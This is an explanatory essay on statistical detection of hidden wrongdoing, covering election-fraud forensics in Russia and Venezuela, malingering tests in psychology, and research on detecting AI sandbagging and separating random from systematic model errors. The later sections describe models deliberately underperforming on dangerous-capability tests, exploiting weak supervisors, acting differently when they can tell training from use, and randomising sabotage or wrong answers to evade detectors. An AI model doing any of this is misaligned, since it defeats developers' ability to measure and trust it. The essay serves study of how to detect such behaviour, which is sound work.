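But Mebane also conceded the main point, that an average different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. Votes for president in Los Angeles deviated strongly from it in 2000 and 2004, and he thought no reasonable person believed that massive fraud there had gone unnoticed. He suggested that the expected average depends on local politics, such as how many people vote tactically. If so, an investigator would have to know what an honest count in a given place looks like before testing one. In 2011 Mebane considered it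 an open question whether such tests could be made useful.

### Turnout that rises with the winner's share

Another approach is to take a method of cheating and work out how it would change the results. Suppose 500 of a polling station's 1,000 registered voters vote, 250 of them for the ruling party. If officials add 200 false ballots for that party, turnout rises from 50% to 70% and the party's share rises from 50% to 64%. When this happens at many stations, high turnout and high support for the party appear together.

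*It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues, 2012) plots turnout against the winner's share of the vote for elections in eleven countries. In most of them, the polling areas form a compact cloud. In Russia and Uganda, the cloud stretches towards high turnout and high support for the winner, with a second cluster near 100% on both.

To measure this, they simulated elections with two kinds of fraud. In *incremental fraud*, officials shift some ballots from non-voters and other parties to the winner. In *extreme fraud*, they give the winner nearly every possible vote. They tried different rates of each and chose the pair that best matched the real results.

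| Election | Areas with incremental fraud | Areas with extreme fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2011 (parliament) | 64% | 3.3% |
| Russia, 2012 (president) | 39% | 2.1% |
| Uganda (president) | 49% | 1.1% |
| Switzerland (parliament) | 0% | 0% |

The estimates for the other countries were zero or nearly so, which suggests that the test seldom raises false alarms. But only fraud can stretch the cloud in the model, whereas an honest election could produce some of the same pattern if a party's supporters live mainly in villages where everyone votes. Finland's cloud spread in two directions after controversy over one party brought out extra voters, and Canada had two clusters because Quebec votes differently from the rest of the country. Klimek and colleagues accepted that such differences could affect the estimate of incremental fraud, but not that they could explain extreme fraud. In Russia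 in 2011, about 3,000 areas with nearly 100% turnout gave every vote to the ruling party, United Russia.

Passing the test is evidence only against fraud that raises turnout. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023) found no significant sign of ballot stuffing, but the test would not detect officials moving votes from one candidate to another, because that leaves turnout unchanged.

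### Too many whole percentages

Rounded numbers, such as vote counts that end in zero, can also be a sign of fraud, but tired officials round numbers too. After Russia's presidential election in 2000, a member of Tatarstan's election commission admitted that there had been fraud, but said that some of the irregularities came from exhausted staff counting in "an expedient way".

*Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2014) avoided this problem by looking at percentages. Russian polling stations report only numbers of ballots, and a round percentage usually requires a count that is not a round number. At a station with 974 registered voters, an official who wants a turnout of 70% has to report that 682 people voted. Fatigue would not lead anyone to that number, but an official whose superiors judge stations by their percentages might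 aim for it.

Researchers counted the polling stations where turnout or the leader's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number, which chance alone should produce at about 19% of stations. For a more exact null model, they simulated each election 10,000 times, with each voter deciding independently and the probabilities set to match the reported results at that voter's station. The model assumes only that honest voters don't coordinate to produce a whole percentage, so it requires no theory of why towns vote differently.

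The Russian elections of 2000 and 2003 matched the simulations. In every federal election from 2004 to 2012, more stations reported whole percentages than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was usually around 1,000 stations out of roughly 95,000, and in 2008 it reached almost 2,000. Elections in Spain, Germany and Poland showed no excess, and neither did Russian percentages ending in a half. Leaving out every station with round ballot counts reduced the Russian excess only slightly.

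The extra whole percentages were nearly all above 70%, and most came from 15 of Russia's 83 regions. When Kobak and colleagues removed those regions, the cluster near 100% turnout and 100% support disappeared as well, and the link between turnout and support became much weaker. Two signs with different innocent explanations therefore came mostly from the same regions.

This evidence is strong for the country as a whole but weak for any one polling station. Chance alone would produce about 17,000 whole percentages, so an excess of 1,000 leaves only about 1 in 18 of those reported unexplained by chance. The excess also doesn't measure how many votes were false, because a dishonest station may not report a whole percentage, and some of its ballots may be genuine.

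Russian officials do not seem to have worried much about detection. Meduza's *Proof that Russia's 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) describes a visible grid of round numbers in the 2021 results and huge spikes in the 2024 results. In September 2026, a small cluster of polling stations still had moderate turnout and gave United Russia about 35%, while the stretched part of the cloud of stations had become much denser. Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, also estimated the party's real share at about 35%, compared with an official 58%. By that estimate, 18 million of its 30 million paper votes would be false.

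*Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed* (Shukshin, 2026) reports other estimates for 2026 that are as low as 9 million. Shukshin examined 73 changes to published results in Moscow and found that all of them moved votes from one party to another, which a method designed to detect ballot stuffing may miss. Meduza also points to the more direct evidence that, at stations with a history of abnormal turnout, the falsification can stop when an observer is present. Genuine enthusiasm for a party would not depend on whether an observer was there.

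### Venezuela's three totals

On 29 July 2024, Venezuela's National Electoral Council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten the opposition candidate, Edmundo González. It had counted 80% of the results, a total of 10,058,774 votes. Caracas Chronicles' *What are the Chances that Maduro Actually Won?* (2024) gives the figures in the first two columns below. The last column multiplies each percentage by that total.

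| | Announced votes | Announced percentage | Percentage × 10,058,774 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro | 5,150,092 | 51.2% | 5,150,092.288 |
| González | 4,445,978 | 44.2% | 4,445,978.108 |
| Others | 462,704 | 4.6% | 462,703.604 |

Each announced total is the last column rounded to a whole vote. A real count would almost never produce totals that match exact tenths of a percent this closely. A tenth of a percentage point is about 10,059 votes here, so only about 1 in 10,059 possible totals for Maduro is the closest whole number to an exact tenth of a percent. The same is true for González, and the probability that both totals match is about 1 in 101 million. If both do, the remaining total almost has to match too, because the three must add up to the overall count.

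People noticed this pattern only after seeing the numbers, so its probability has to be adjusted for other patterns they might have noticed instead. But even if 1,000 other patterns would have seemed just as striking, an honest count would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing any of them.

CounterPunch's *CNN’s Fraudulent Analysis of Fraud in the Venezuelan Presidential Election* (2024) objected that the council had only rounded its percentages for display, as election officials normally do. It applied the same calculation to the 2020 US election, where 51.31% of the total gives Biden 81,266,524 votes instead of the 81,268,924 he received. This example undermines the objection, because an error like Biden's 2,400 votes is expected when working backwards from a rounded percentage, but the same calculation came within one vote of Maduro's reported total.

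The totals are therefore very strong evidence that someone calculated the votes from the percentages, but they do not show where the percentages came from. Someone may have chosen 51.2% to give Maduro a victory, or a clerk who had received only the overall total and correctly rounded percentages may have multiplied them to fill in a table. Both explanations predict the same digits, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Diario de Los Andes' *Terence Tao, ganador del Nobel de Matemáticas*, called manipulation a plausible explanation and chance an implausible one. That comparison is right, but it omits the possibility that a clerk calculated the votes from genuine percentages.

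### What the tally sheets added

Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet when a polling station closes, and party representatives are entitled to copies. The opposition collected sheets from 81.7% of stations and published them online. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had sent observers, reports in *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) that these sheets show 7,156,462 votes (67.1%) for González and 3,241,461 (30.4%) for Maduro.

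González's lead on these sheets was 3,915,001 votes, but only 3,576,544 people were registered at the stations whose sheets were missing. If all of them had voted for Maduro, he would still have lost, by 47.8% to 50.2%. So if the sheets are genuine, a clerk working from correct percentages could not have arrived at 51.2%, which rules out the innocent explanation.

There is good evidence that the sheets are genuine. The Carter Center examined originals and found that they were printed on the council's security paper and carried the signatures of polling staff and party representatives, as well as digital signatures from the machines. The online photographs varied in quality and format, as expected if thousands of people took them on their own phones. The Center also checked the opposition's transcriptions for 100 randomly chosen stations and found no errors. Inventing the official result took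 three multiplications, but forging the sheets would have meant producing more than 24,000 consistent ones almost overnight.

The council could have challenged the sheets by publishing its own results for each station. It said a cyberattack had prevented this, though it could have given the parties a copy on a flash drive. It also cancelled all three post-election audits, including one that would have compared the results stored in a random sample of machines with those the central computers received. Without those records, the public still cannot tell who chose the 51.2% figure.

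## Faked incapacity in patients and in AI models

Someone who fakes memory loss, perhaps to win compensation after a car accident, tries to score low on a memory test. Psychologists catch some fakers because they score implausibly low or miss questions that injured patients find easy. Researchers have recently tried similar tests on AI models, which might hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly when tested for it.

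### Scores worse than guessing

In a *forced-choice test*, the examiner shows a person something, then asks them to choose between two answers, guessing if necessary. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning. A person who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right. Someone who is pretending not to remember may choose wrong answers on purpose, but can do this consistently only if they know the right ones.

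With 50 questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average. The probability of getting 15 or fewer right is

P(15 or fewer) = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 15)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0033

Here C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. A guesser would score this badly about once in 300 tests. The null model treats each answer as a coin toss, so the calculation needs no information about how brain injuries affect memory.

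*Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* describes a patient, Mrs X, who took three such tests of 50 questions each and scored 26, 15 and 23. Someone who was guessing would score 15 or less on at least one of three tests only about 1% of the time. The 15 came on the second test, which people with genuine memory problems usually pass easily. A score that low implies the right answers affected her choices, but it doesn't show her motive. The American Psychiatric Association's definition of malingering, quoted in *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, requires symptoms to be intentional and "motivated by external incentives".

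Many fakers never score below chance on forced-choice tests. In laboratory studies reviewed by Orthey and colleagues, these tests caught only 40% to 60% of people told to fake and cleared about 95% of genuine cases. Roughly 40% of the fakers said they had chosen wrong answers, but 45% to 50% had mixed right and wrong answers so that their scores would look like guessing.

Orthey and colleagues looked for signs that would catch this second group. They asked students to fake red-green colour blindness and pick the green square from a red and green pair 100 times. They analysed the 73 students who said they had mixed their answers. In the standard version of the test, the students' totals looked like guessing, but their sequences were slightly unusual. People trying to be random switch between right and wrong about 60% of the time, whereas real guessers switch 50% of the time. This adds about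 two switches in 20 answers, which is no more than chance variation, but about ten in 100 answers, which is twice the typical chance variation. Even with 100 answers, the test was only moderately accurate. Given one faker and one simulated guesser, it would rank the faker as more suspicious 69% of the time.

The other sign was a change in score with apparent difficulty. For 36 of the students, the colours varied from vivid to faint. This would make no difference to someone who could not tell red from green, but ten of the 36 (28%) got significantly more or fewer answers right as the colours got stronger. The same happened in 5% of simulated guessers, so the likelihood ratio was about 5.6.

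Fakers may also misjudge how real patients respond to difficulty. Orthey and colleagues describe a man who had to recognise a five-digit number after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. A five-year-old child scored above chance at all three delays. The man scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the longer delays, as though he thought someone with a bad memory should do worse. In a study using puzzles, fakers scored below chance on the easy ones and close to chance on the hard ones. Genuine scores start high and fall gradually as the puzzles get harder.

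### Cut-offs set on injured patients

The most widely used test of this kind, the *Test of Memory Malingering* (TOMM), looks harder than it is. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the procedure. The examiner shows 50 line drawings, then shows each one again beside a new drawing and asks which is familiar. The person then goes through the drawings a second time. Most people with real brain injuries can still remember enough to score above about 45 on the second round, so clinicians become suspicious of anything lower. They do not have to wait for a score below 25, the average from guessing.

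*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the Test of Memory Malingering* (Martin, Schroeder and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies. At the usual cut-offs, 46% to 56% of fakers failed the test (its *sensitivity*), and 96% to 98% of genuine cases passed (its *specificity*). If the true figures are 50% and 97%, fakers are about 17 times as likely to fail as genuine cases, which is the *likelihood ratio* for failing the test.

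American specialists have estimated that roughly 30% of people claiming compensation are faking, compared with roughly 8% of ordinary patients. If those rates are right, a claimant who fails the test has an 88% chance of being a faker, and an ordinary patient who fails has a 59% chance. Passing is much weaker evidence, because half of all fakers pass. It lowers the probability that a claimant is faking only from 30% to 18%.

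The right cut-off also depends on the comparison group. Martin and colleagues found that the test's specificity was far too low for people with dementia, who may fail because they cannot remember the drawings. Using several tests catches more fakers. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) found that, among 1,032 people undergoing forensic assessment, several tests were more likely than one to produce a below-chance score. But using more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If three independent tests each wrongly fail 3% of honest people, about 9% of honest people will fail at least one.

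Fakers can also prepare for tests. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* (Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey in which 48% of American lawyers thought they should tell clients about psychological tests. The study gave a 100-question forced-choice memory test to 33 patients with head injuries and 123 healthy people. Some of the healthy people did their best and others faked an injury. One group of fakers also received advice about how such tests work.

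| Group | Average score out of 100 | Scored below 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Injured patients doing their best | 97.8 | 10% |
| Healthy people doing their best | 97.6 | 0% |
| Fakers without advice about the tests | 86.6 | 63% |
| Fakers with advice about the tests | 93.7 | 42% |

Injured patients, most of them with severe injuries, did as well as healthy people. The fakers did worse, but their averages were still far above the 50 expected from guessing, so a test for below-chance scores would have missed most of them. Coaching reduced the likelihood ratio of a score below 95 from about 6 to about 4. Learning only about the symptoms of brain injury did not help the fakers. These ratios are rough because the 10% false-alarm rate comes from only about three patients.

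Failing a cut-off is also more ambiguous than scoring below chance. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* says research has yet to establish what scores below the cut-off but far above chance mean, since neurological illness or the test conditions may affect them. Clinicians often attribute such scores to poor effort, but *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* notes the objection that faking a bad performance may itself take considerable effort.

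### Models trained to underperform

An AI model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately underperforms on a test. This matters because developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and use the results to decide what precautions to take. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a model could come to hide an ability. A dishonest developer could train it to do so. A developer might also try to erase dangerous knowledge but only stop the model from showing it. Or the model might reason that a low score would serve its own goals.

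To test a detector, researchers need models whose real abilities they already know. One common method is *password-locking*, which trains a model to do badly unless its input contains a particular piece of text. If the model scores 40% without the password and 70% with it, it must have had the ability all along, provided the password doesn't help answer the questions. Psychologists can't check their patients this way, so they often rely on volunteers told to fake. Some AI researchers similarly instruct a model to do badly.

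A password shows that a model is underperforming, but not that it is doing so strategically. A locked model responds to whether the password is present and may not consider what a low score would achieve, so it might not be acting deliberately in the sense used for the deleted log file. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned a reflex without understanding that they were underperforming. A model with its own reasons for underperforming might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal them, or harder, because it might resist attempts to bring out its abilities.

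Asking the model directly is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary Meta models. A model with 70 billion weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) gave answers that wrongly indicated sandbagging on three questions, and one with 8 billion did so on six.

### Below-chance scores in language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the psychologists' below-chance test on three small models. Each answered 500 exam questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so a guesser would get 10% right. When told to underperform, none of the models scored significantly below chance in any subject. Cacioli also gave a more specific instruction, to choose the answer least likely to be correct. The results for economics were typical:

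| Model | Normal instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

In Cacioli (2026), *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Qwen and Phi could have avoided the right answers, but largely did not follow the instruction to underperform. Llama followed it by favouring certain letters. It answered E to 51% of the questions, and still answered E 50% of the time after Cacioli moved all the options to different letters. It therefore got 72% of the questions right when the correct answer was E but only 4% when it was A, compared with 38% overall under normal instructions.

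A sudden preference for one letter could be a warning sign, and an evaluator can look for it without access to the model's weights. But Cacioli saw it in only one model in that experiment, and nobody knows how often an honest model would show the same preference under some other unusual instruction.

*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an extreme pattern that may have an innocent explanation. Llama was told to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one. It chose option I for 99.9% of the questions, the same letter it gave when the prompt contained no question. The two-step instruction may have been too difficult for it.

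These models are much smaller than the leading ones, which might follow such instructions better. A below-chance score would still be strong evidence that a model knew the answers. It wouldn't by itself show that the model was sandbagging, since Qwen and Phi scored below chance by following instructions.

### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

A model that fails only selected questions may have a believable total but an odd pattern of answers. *Item response theory*, a set of methods from human testing, provides a way to measure this. Its basic formula is

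P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the ability of the person or model, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 faces an easy question with *b* = −2 and a hard one with *b* = 2, both with *a* = 1.5. It should pass the easy question 95% of the time and the hard one 5%. The probability that it passes only the easy question is about 91%, and the probability that it passes only the hard one is about 0.2%, although both results give a score of one out of two.

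In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this to 196 harmful requests, where a model passes by refusing. They told each model that it was being tested and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every request, some only for the type of request they normally handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. They call the result sandbagging, though here the models hid harmful tendencies instead of abilities.

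They set the threshold using the answers of 171 models under ordinary conditions and accepted a false-alarm rate of 10%, much as clinicians set cut-offs on patients. The test then flagged 90% of runs in which the model was cautious only on its worst type of request and 97% of runs with the trigger phrase. When the caution applied to every request, the test flagged only 35% of runs, because the model's answers resembled those of a model that was always cautious.

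Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught most of the remaining cases by comparing a model's results with its own earlier ones. Together the two methods detected 94% to 97% of sandbagging runs of each kind. But an ordinary software update could also change a model's results, and an evaluator testing a new model has no earlier results to compare. The pattern test alone would also raise many false alarms if sandbagging were rare. If 1 model in 100 sandbagged selectively, only about 8% of flagged models would be doing so.

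### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested detectors under harder conditions. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password. The honest models were not allowed to score more than 5 points below the models they were made from, but some had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

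The investigators had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could question the models and examine their internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They could compare results with those from a small model known to be honest. To win, they had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%.

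| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Someone tossing a coin for each model would average 2.5 correct, and would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first result does not prove that the evidence was worse than having none. The investigators' confidence is more worrying. In the first phase they wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be released. Taylor and colleagues think the rules of the game probably encouraged exaggerated probabilities.

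Reading the models' answers produced many false alarms. An automated analysis flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science test as suspiciously close to 50%, although any other score could also have been called suspicious for some reason. Yew was a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected a model of its apparent size to do better and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, and its mistakes looked genuine.

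Prompts designed to bring out hidden ability did not separate models faking incapacity from honest ones either. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the test. The investigators correctly suspected Oak after it improved by 8 points on the hacking tasks, but they could not distinguish gains like this from the honest models' gains.

The most informative method in the first phase was a *probe*, a simple formula that scores a model's internal activity. The investigators trained it on examples of a model playing an honest or dishonest character. Cedar scored high on many tests, and later checks showed that it scored lower when it had its password. But the probe also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and it did not work on Oak. The investigators did not trust it enough to change their minds about Cedar.

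In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the investigators caught one of two sandbaggers by reading its answers and became moderately suspicious of the other. They raised no false alarms about the honest models, which had no distracting habits. With only ten models and one team of investigators across both games, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how accurate any detector would be in general.

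### Random changes to a model's weights

In 2024, researchers reported that adding random noise to a sandbagging model's weights could raise its score, while honest models usually got worse. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that noise may disrupt the learned tendency to underperform before it does much damage to the underlying ability. Like the secret signal added to a plant's controls, the noise is a deliberate disturbance that should produce a different response if something is being hidden.

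After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this method, dividing each model's best accuracy under noise by its normal accuracy. The average ratio was 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not. The difference was statistically significant, but individual results varied too much to be reliable. The team had typically seen a ratio of about 2 in models merely told to underperform.

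Choosing the best of several results can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose noise has no effect on a model's true accuracy of 50%, and an evaluator tests it at ten noise levels, with 100 questions at each. If chance makes each score vary independently by about 5 points, the best of the ten scores will average nearly 58%, or about 1.15 times the true accuracy. The evaluator would need to repeat the test on new questions at the noise level that scored best to find out whether the improvement was real.

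Random changes can also produce real improvements in models that are not sandbagging. *Neural Thickets* (2026) improved the performance of OLMo3-7B by searching among random changes to its weights. The model's training data and methods are public and include no training to underperform.

### Gains after brief training

Training was the most effective method in the auditing game. The investigators repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct worked answer from a stronger model, then tested it on the remaining questions. One example is usually too little to teach a difficult subject, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar improved greatly on many tests, which raised the estimated probability that it was sandbagging to 96%.

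The investigators did not have time to try this training on the hacking tasks. Later experiments showed that it would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points. Oak's password raised the score by only 13, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. The investigators wrongly cleared Oak because training it on other subjects had not improved its hacking at all.

Training also improved honest models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on the science test, so the investigators continued to suspect it. Nearly every model became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after training, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the example. A model that improves after training may therefore have hidden its ability, unintentionally failed to show it, or learned something new.

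Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the test before measuring dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. If the training brings out the full ability, the developer gets an accurate measurement without having to decide why the earlier score was low.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) later achieved similar results without retraining. The method finds a quantity inside the model that differs between honest and sandbagging answers, then sets it to the value it has in honest answers. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance. A setting found using school science questions also unlocked knowledge about hazardous subjects. But the setting that worked depended on whether the model sandbagged because of instructions, training on examples, or rewards,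 so an evaluator who did not know the cause might look for the wrong one.

Training is harder when nobody can reliably produce correct answers. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested models on maths, science and programming, using supervisors weaker than the models. It found that training on the supervisors' examples, followed by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards answers the supervisors rate highly, could reliably restore performance. Neither step was reliable alone, according to a summary by MATS, a research training programme. With reinforcement learning alone, models almost always learned to exploit the supervisors' mistakes instead of doing better work. The combination failed if a model could tell training from normal use, because it could then do well during training and underperform again afterwards.

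The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* notes that the tasks were short and that the tests did not distinguish honest failure from deliberate sabotage. In a long research project, a model might read the wrong data file or make a subtle logical error, and a poor result would not show whether the mistake was deliberate.

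## Random and systematic errors in AI models

If a model reads the wrong data file halfway through a research project, its developer can rerun the project many times and count how often the mistake recurs, whereas the investigators of the Spanish blackout had only one blackout to study. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to separate random errors from systematic ones. They wanted to know whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. Repeated runs can show how consistent an error is, but they are a poor test of whether it was deliberate.

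The idea came from one of the co-authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who had asked small groups of people to rank 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models. Those ranked as more intelligent by one group tended to be ranked as less coherent by another. The 2026 paper used measurements instead of people's impressions.

### Two models that are wrong equally often

The method uses a formula from statistics:

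error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply it to many models trained separately. Hägele and colleagues instead ran the same finished model many times. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* measures how much individual runs differ from the average. They defined *error-incoherence* as

error-incoherence = variance / error

For a whole test, the measure is the sum of the variance on all the questions divided by the total error. A result of 0 means the model gives the same answer to a question on every run, so its errors always recur. A result near 1 means nearly all the error comes from differences between runs.

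Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and A is right. Two models answer it 100 times each, and each is wrong 90 times. One model chooses B every time it is wrong, while the other chooses B, C and D 30 times each. We can represent each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A wrong answer differs from it by 1 in two places, so its squared error is 2. Both models therefore have an average squared error of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

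| | Always B when wrong | B, C and D equally when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Bias² | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 | 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² = 1.08 |
| Variance | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Even a model that guessed each of the four options equally often would score only 0.5, because its average answer would be far from the right one.

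The distinction helps in deciding how to reduce errors, because averaging several runs lowers the variance but not the bias. With ten runs averaged, the error of the model that spreads its mistakes falls from 1.8 to about 1.15, while the other model's falls only to 1.64. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini. They noted that averaging is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because it may not be able to undo an action and try again.

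### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems marked by automatic tests, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten sets of example questions in the prompt and ran each model three times with each set.

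Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same science question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer runs were considerably more incoherent. The same was true of longer sequences of actions on the software problems.

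This does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. When the researchers raised the limit on how long a model could reason, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggested that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that, in most of the models it tested, a model's values influenced its numerical estimates less when it reasoned for longer. But a first estimate on the side the model disfavoured seemed to lead to both longer reasoning and a less biased final answer, so the link may not mean that longer reasoning reduces bias.

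Model size had mixed effects on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy general knowledge questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the increase on the hardest questions. Larger models made fewer errors overall, so a higher share of error from variance did not mean they were less reliable.

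Model size had a clearer effect in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. But a small network that stops in the wrong place may be too weak to follow the path, in which case its bias would not be evidence about its objective.

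### Results from newer models

The main models all date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication on the leading models of 2026. Related studies show that newer models still make both kinds of error. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), AI agents attempted difficult scientific programming tasks. For 28% of the combinations of model and task, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure. This happened on 33 of 85 tasks for Google's Gemini and on 8 for OpenAI's Astra. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes three very different outcomes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same office task, while a model called Doubao got the same low score all three times on another task.

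Some researchers have concluded that errors are mainly systematic. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models each question about mortgage applications twice, with a different set of documents each time. After a wrong answer on the first set, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to be wrong on the second as after a right answer. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and at least 3 for every model. Toles and colleagues attributed the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs rather than chance.

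That conclusion is too strong, because differences in difficulty between questions can also produce high ratios. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of error on a fifth of the questions and a 1% chance on the rest, and every error is random. The ratio would be about 7, because an error on the first set of documents suggests that the question is one of the hard ones.

In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked models each question 20 times and studied the questions on which the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers often fell on a single option, especially in larger models and in those trained to reason. The apparent contradiction with Hägele and colleagues may come from this choice of questions, which favours concentrated errors. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over three other options, the right answer is still the most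 common, so Shen and Yao would have left that question out.

Results also depend on what the researchers vary. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that about 90% of the variation in a typical model's moral judgements across different forms of a question came from the form itself, and only about 10% from running the same form again. An error could therefore recur on every run with one wording and disappear with another. Researchers who only repeated the original wording would count the error as bias, but if they also varied the wording, they would count some of it as variance. Hägele and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt for the science and general knowledge questions, but only reran the same prompt for the AI safety questions.

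*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) did vary the wording, and found that larger Qwen3 models answered more consistently. Variance could still account for a larger share of their errors, because models that are right more often tend to be more consistent overall.

### Why consistency is weak evidence of intent

If a model deletes a log file because training rewarded tidy folders, it will do so on nearly every run. Its error will be almost all bias, even though it isn't trying to hide anything. A misconception learned from the training data would also recur from run to run. Hägele and colleagues accept that a flawed training objective produces bias, and they expect this bias to dominate the errors of very capable models if developers reward the wrong thing.

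A deliberate act can also look random. Suppose a model deletes the log on a fraction *p* of runs and otherwise leaves it alone. The squared error is 2*p* and the bias² is 2*p*², so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that deletes the log on 2% of runs scores 0.98, whether it is trying to hide a failed test or occasionally has an unlucky sample. When only two outcomes are possible, incoherence is the share of runs that go right and contains no further information about the cause. The same is true of a single pass-or-fail test in the software problems.

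Now suppose the model deletes the log on every run of one task in fifty, because only that task's log records a failure. The overall rate is still 2%, but error-incoherence is 0, because the model always does the same thing on a given task. An investigator would learn more from knowing which task it was than from the score.

An adversary may also have good reason to vary its behaviour. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. A model trying to sabotage a program could insert a different bug on each run, and a sandbagging model could mix right and wrong answers, as many human fakers do.

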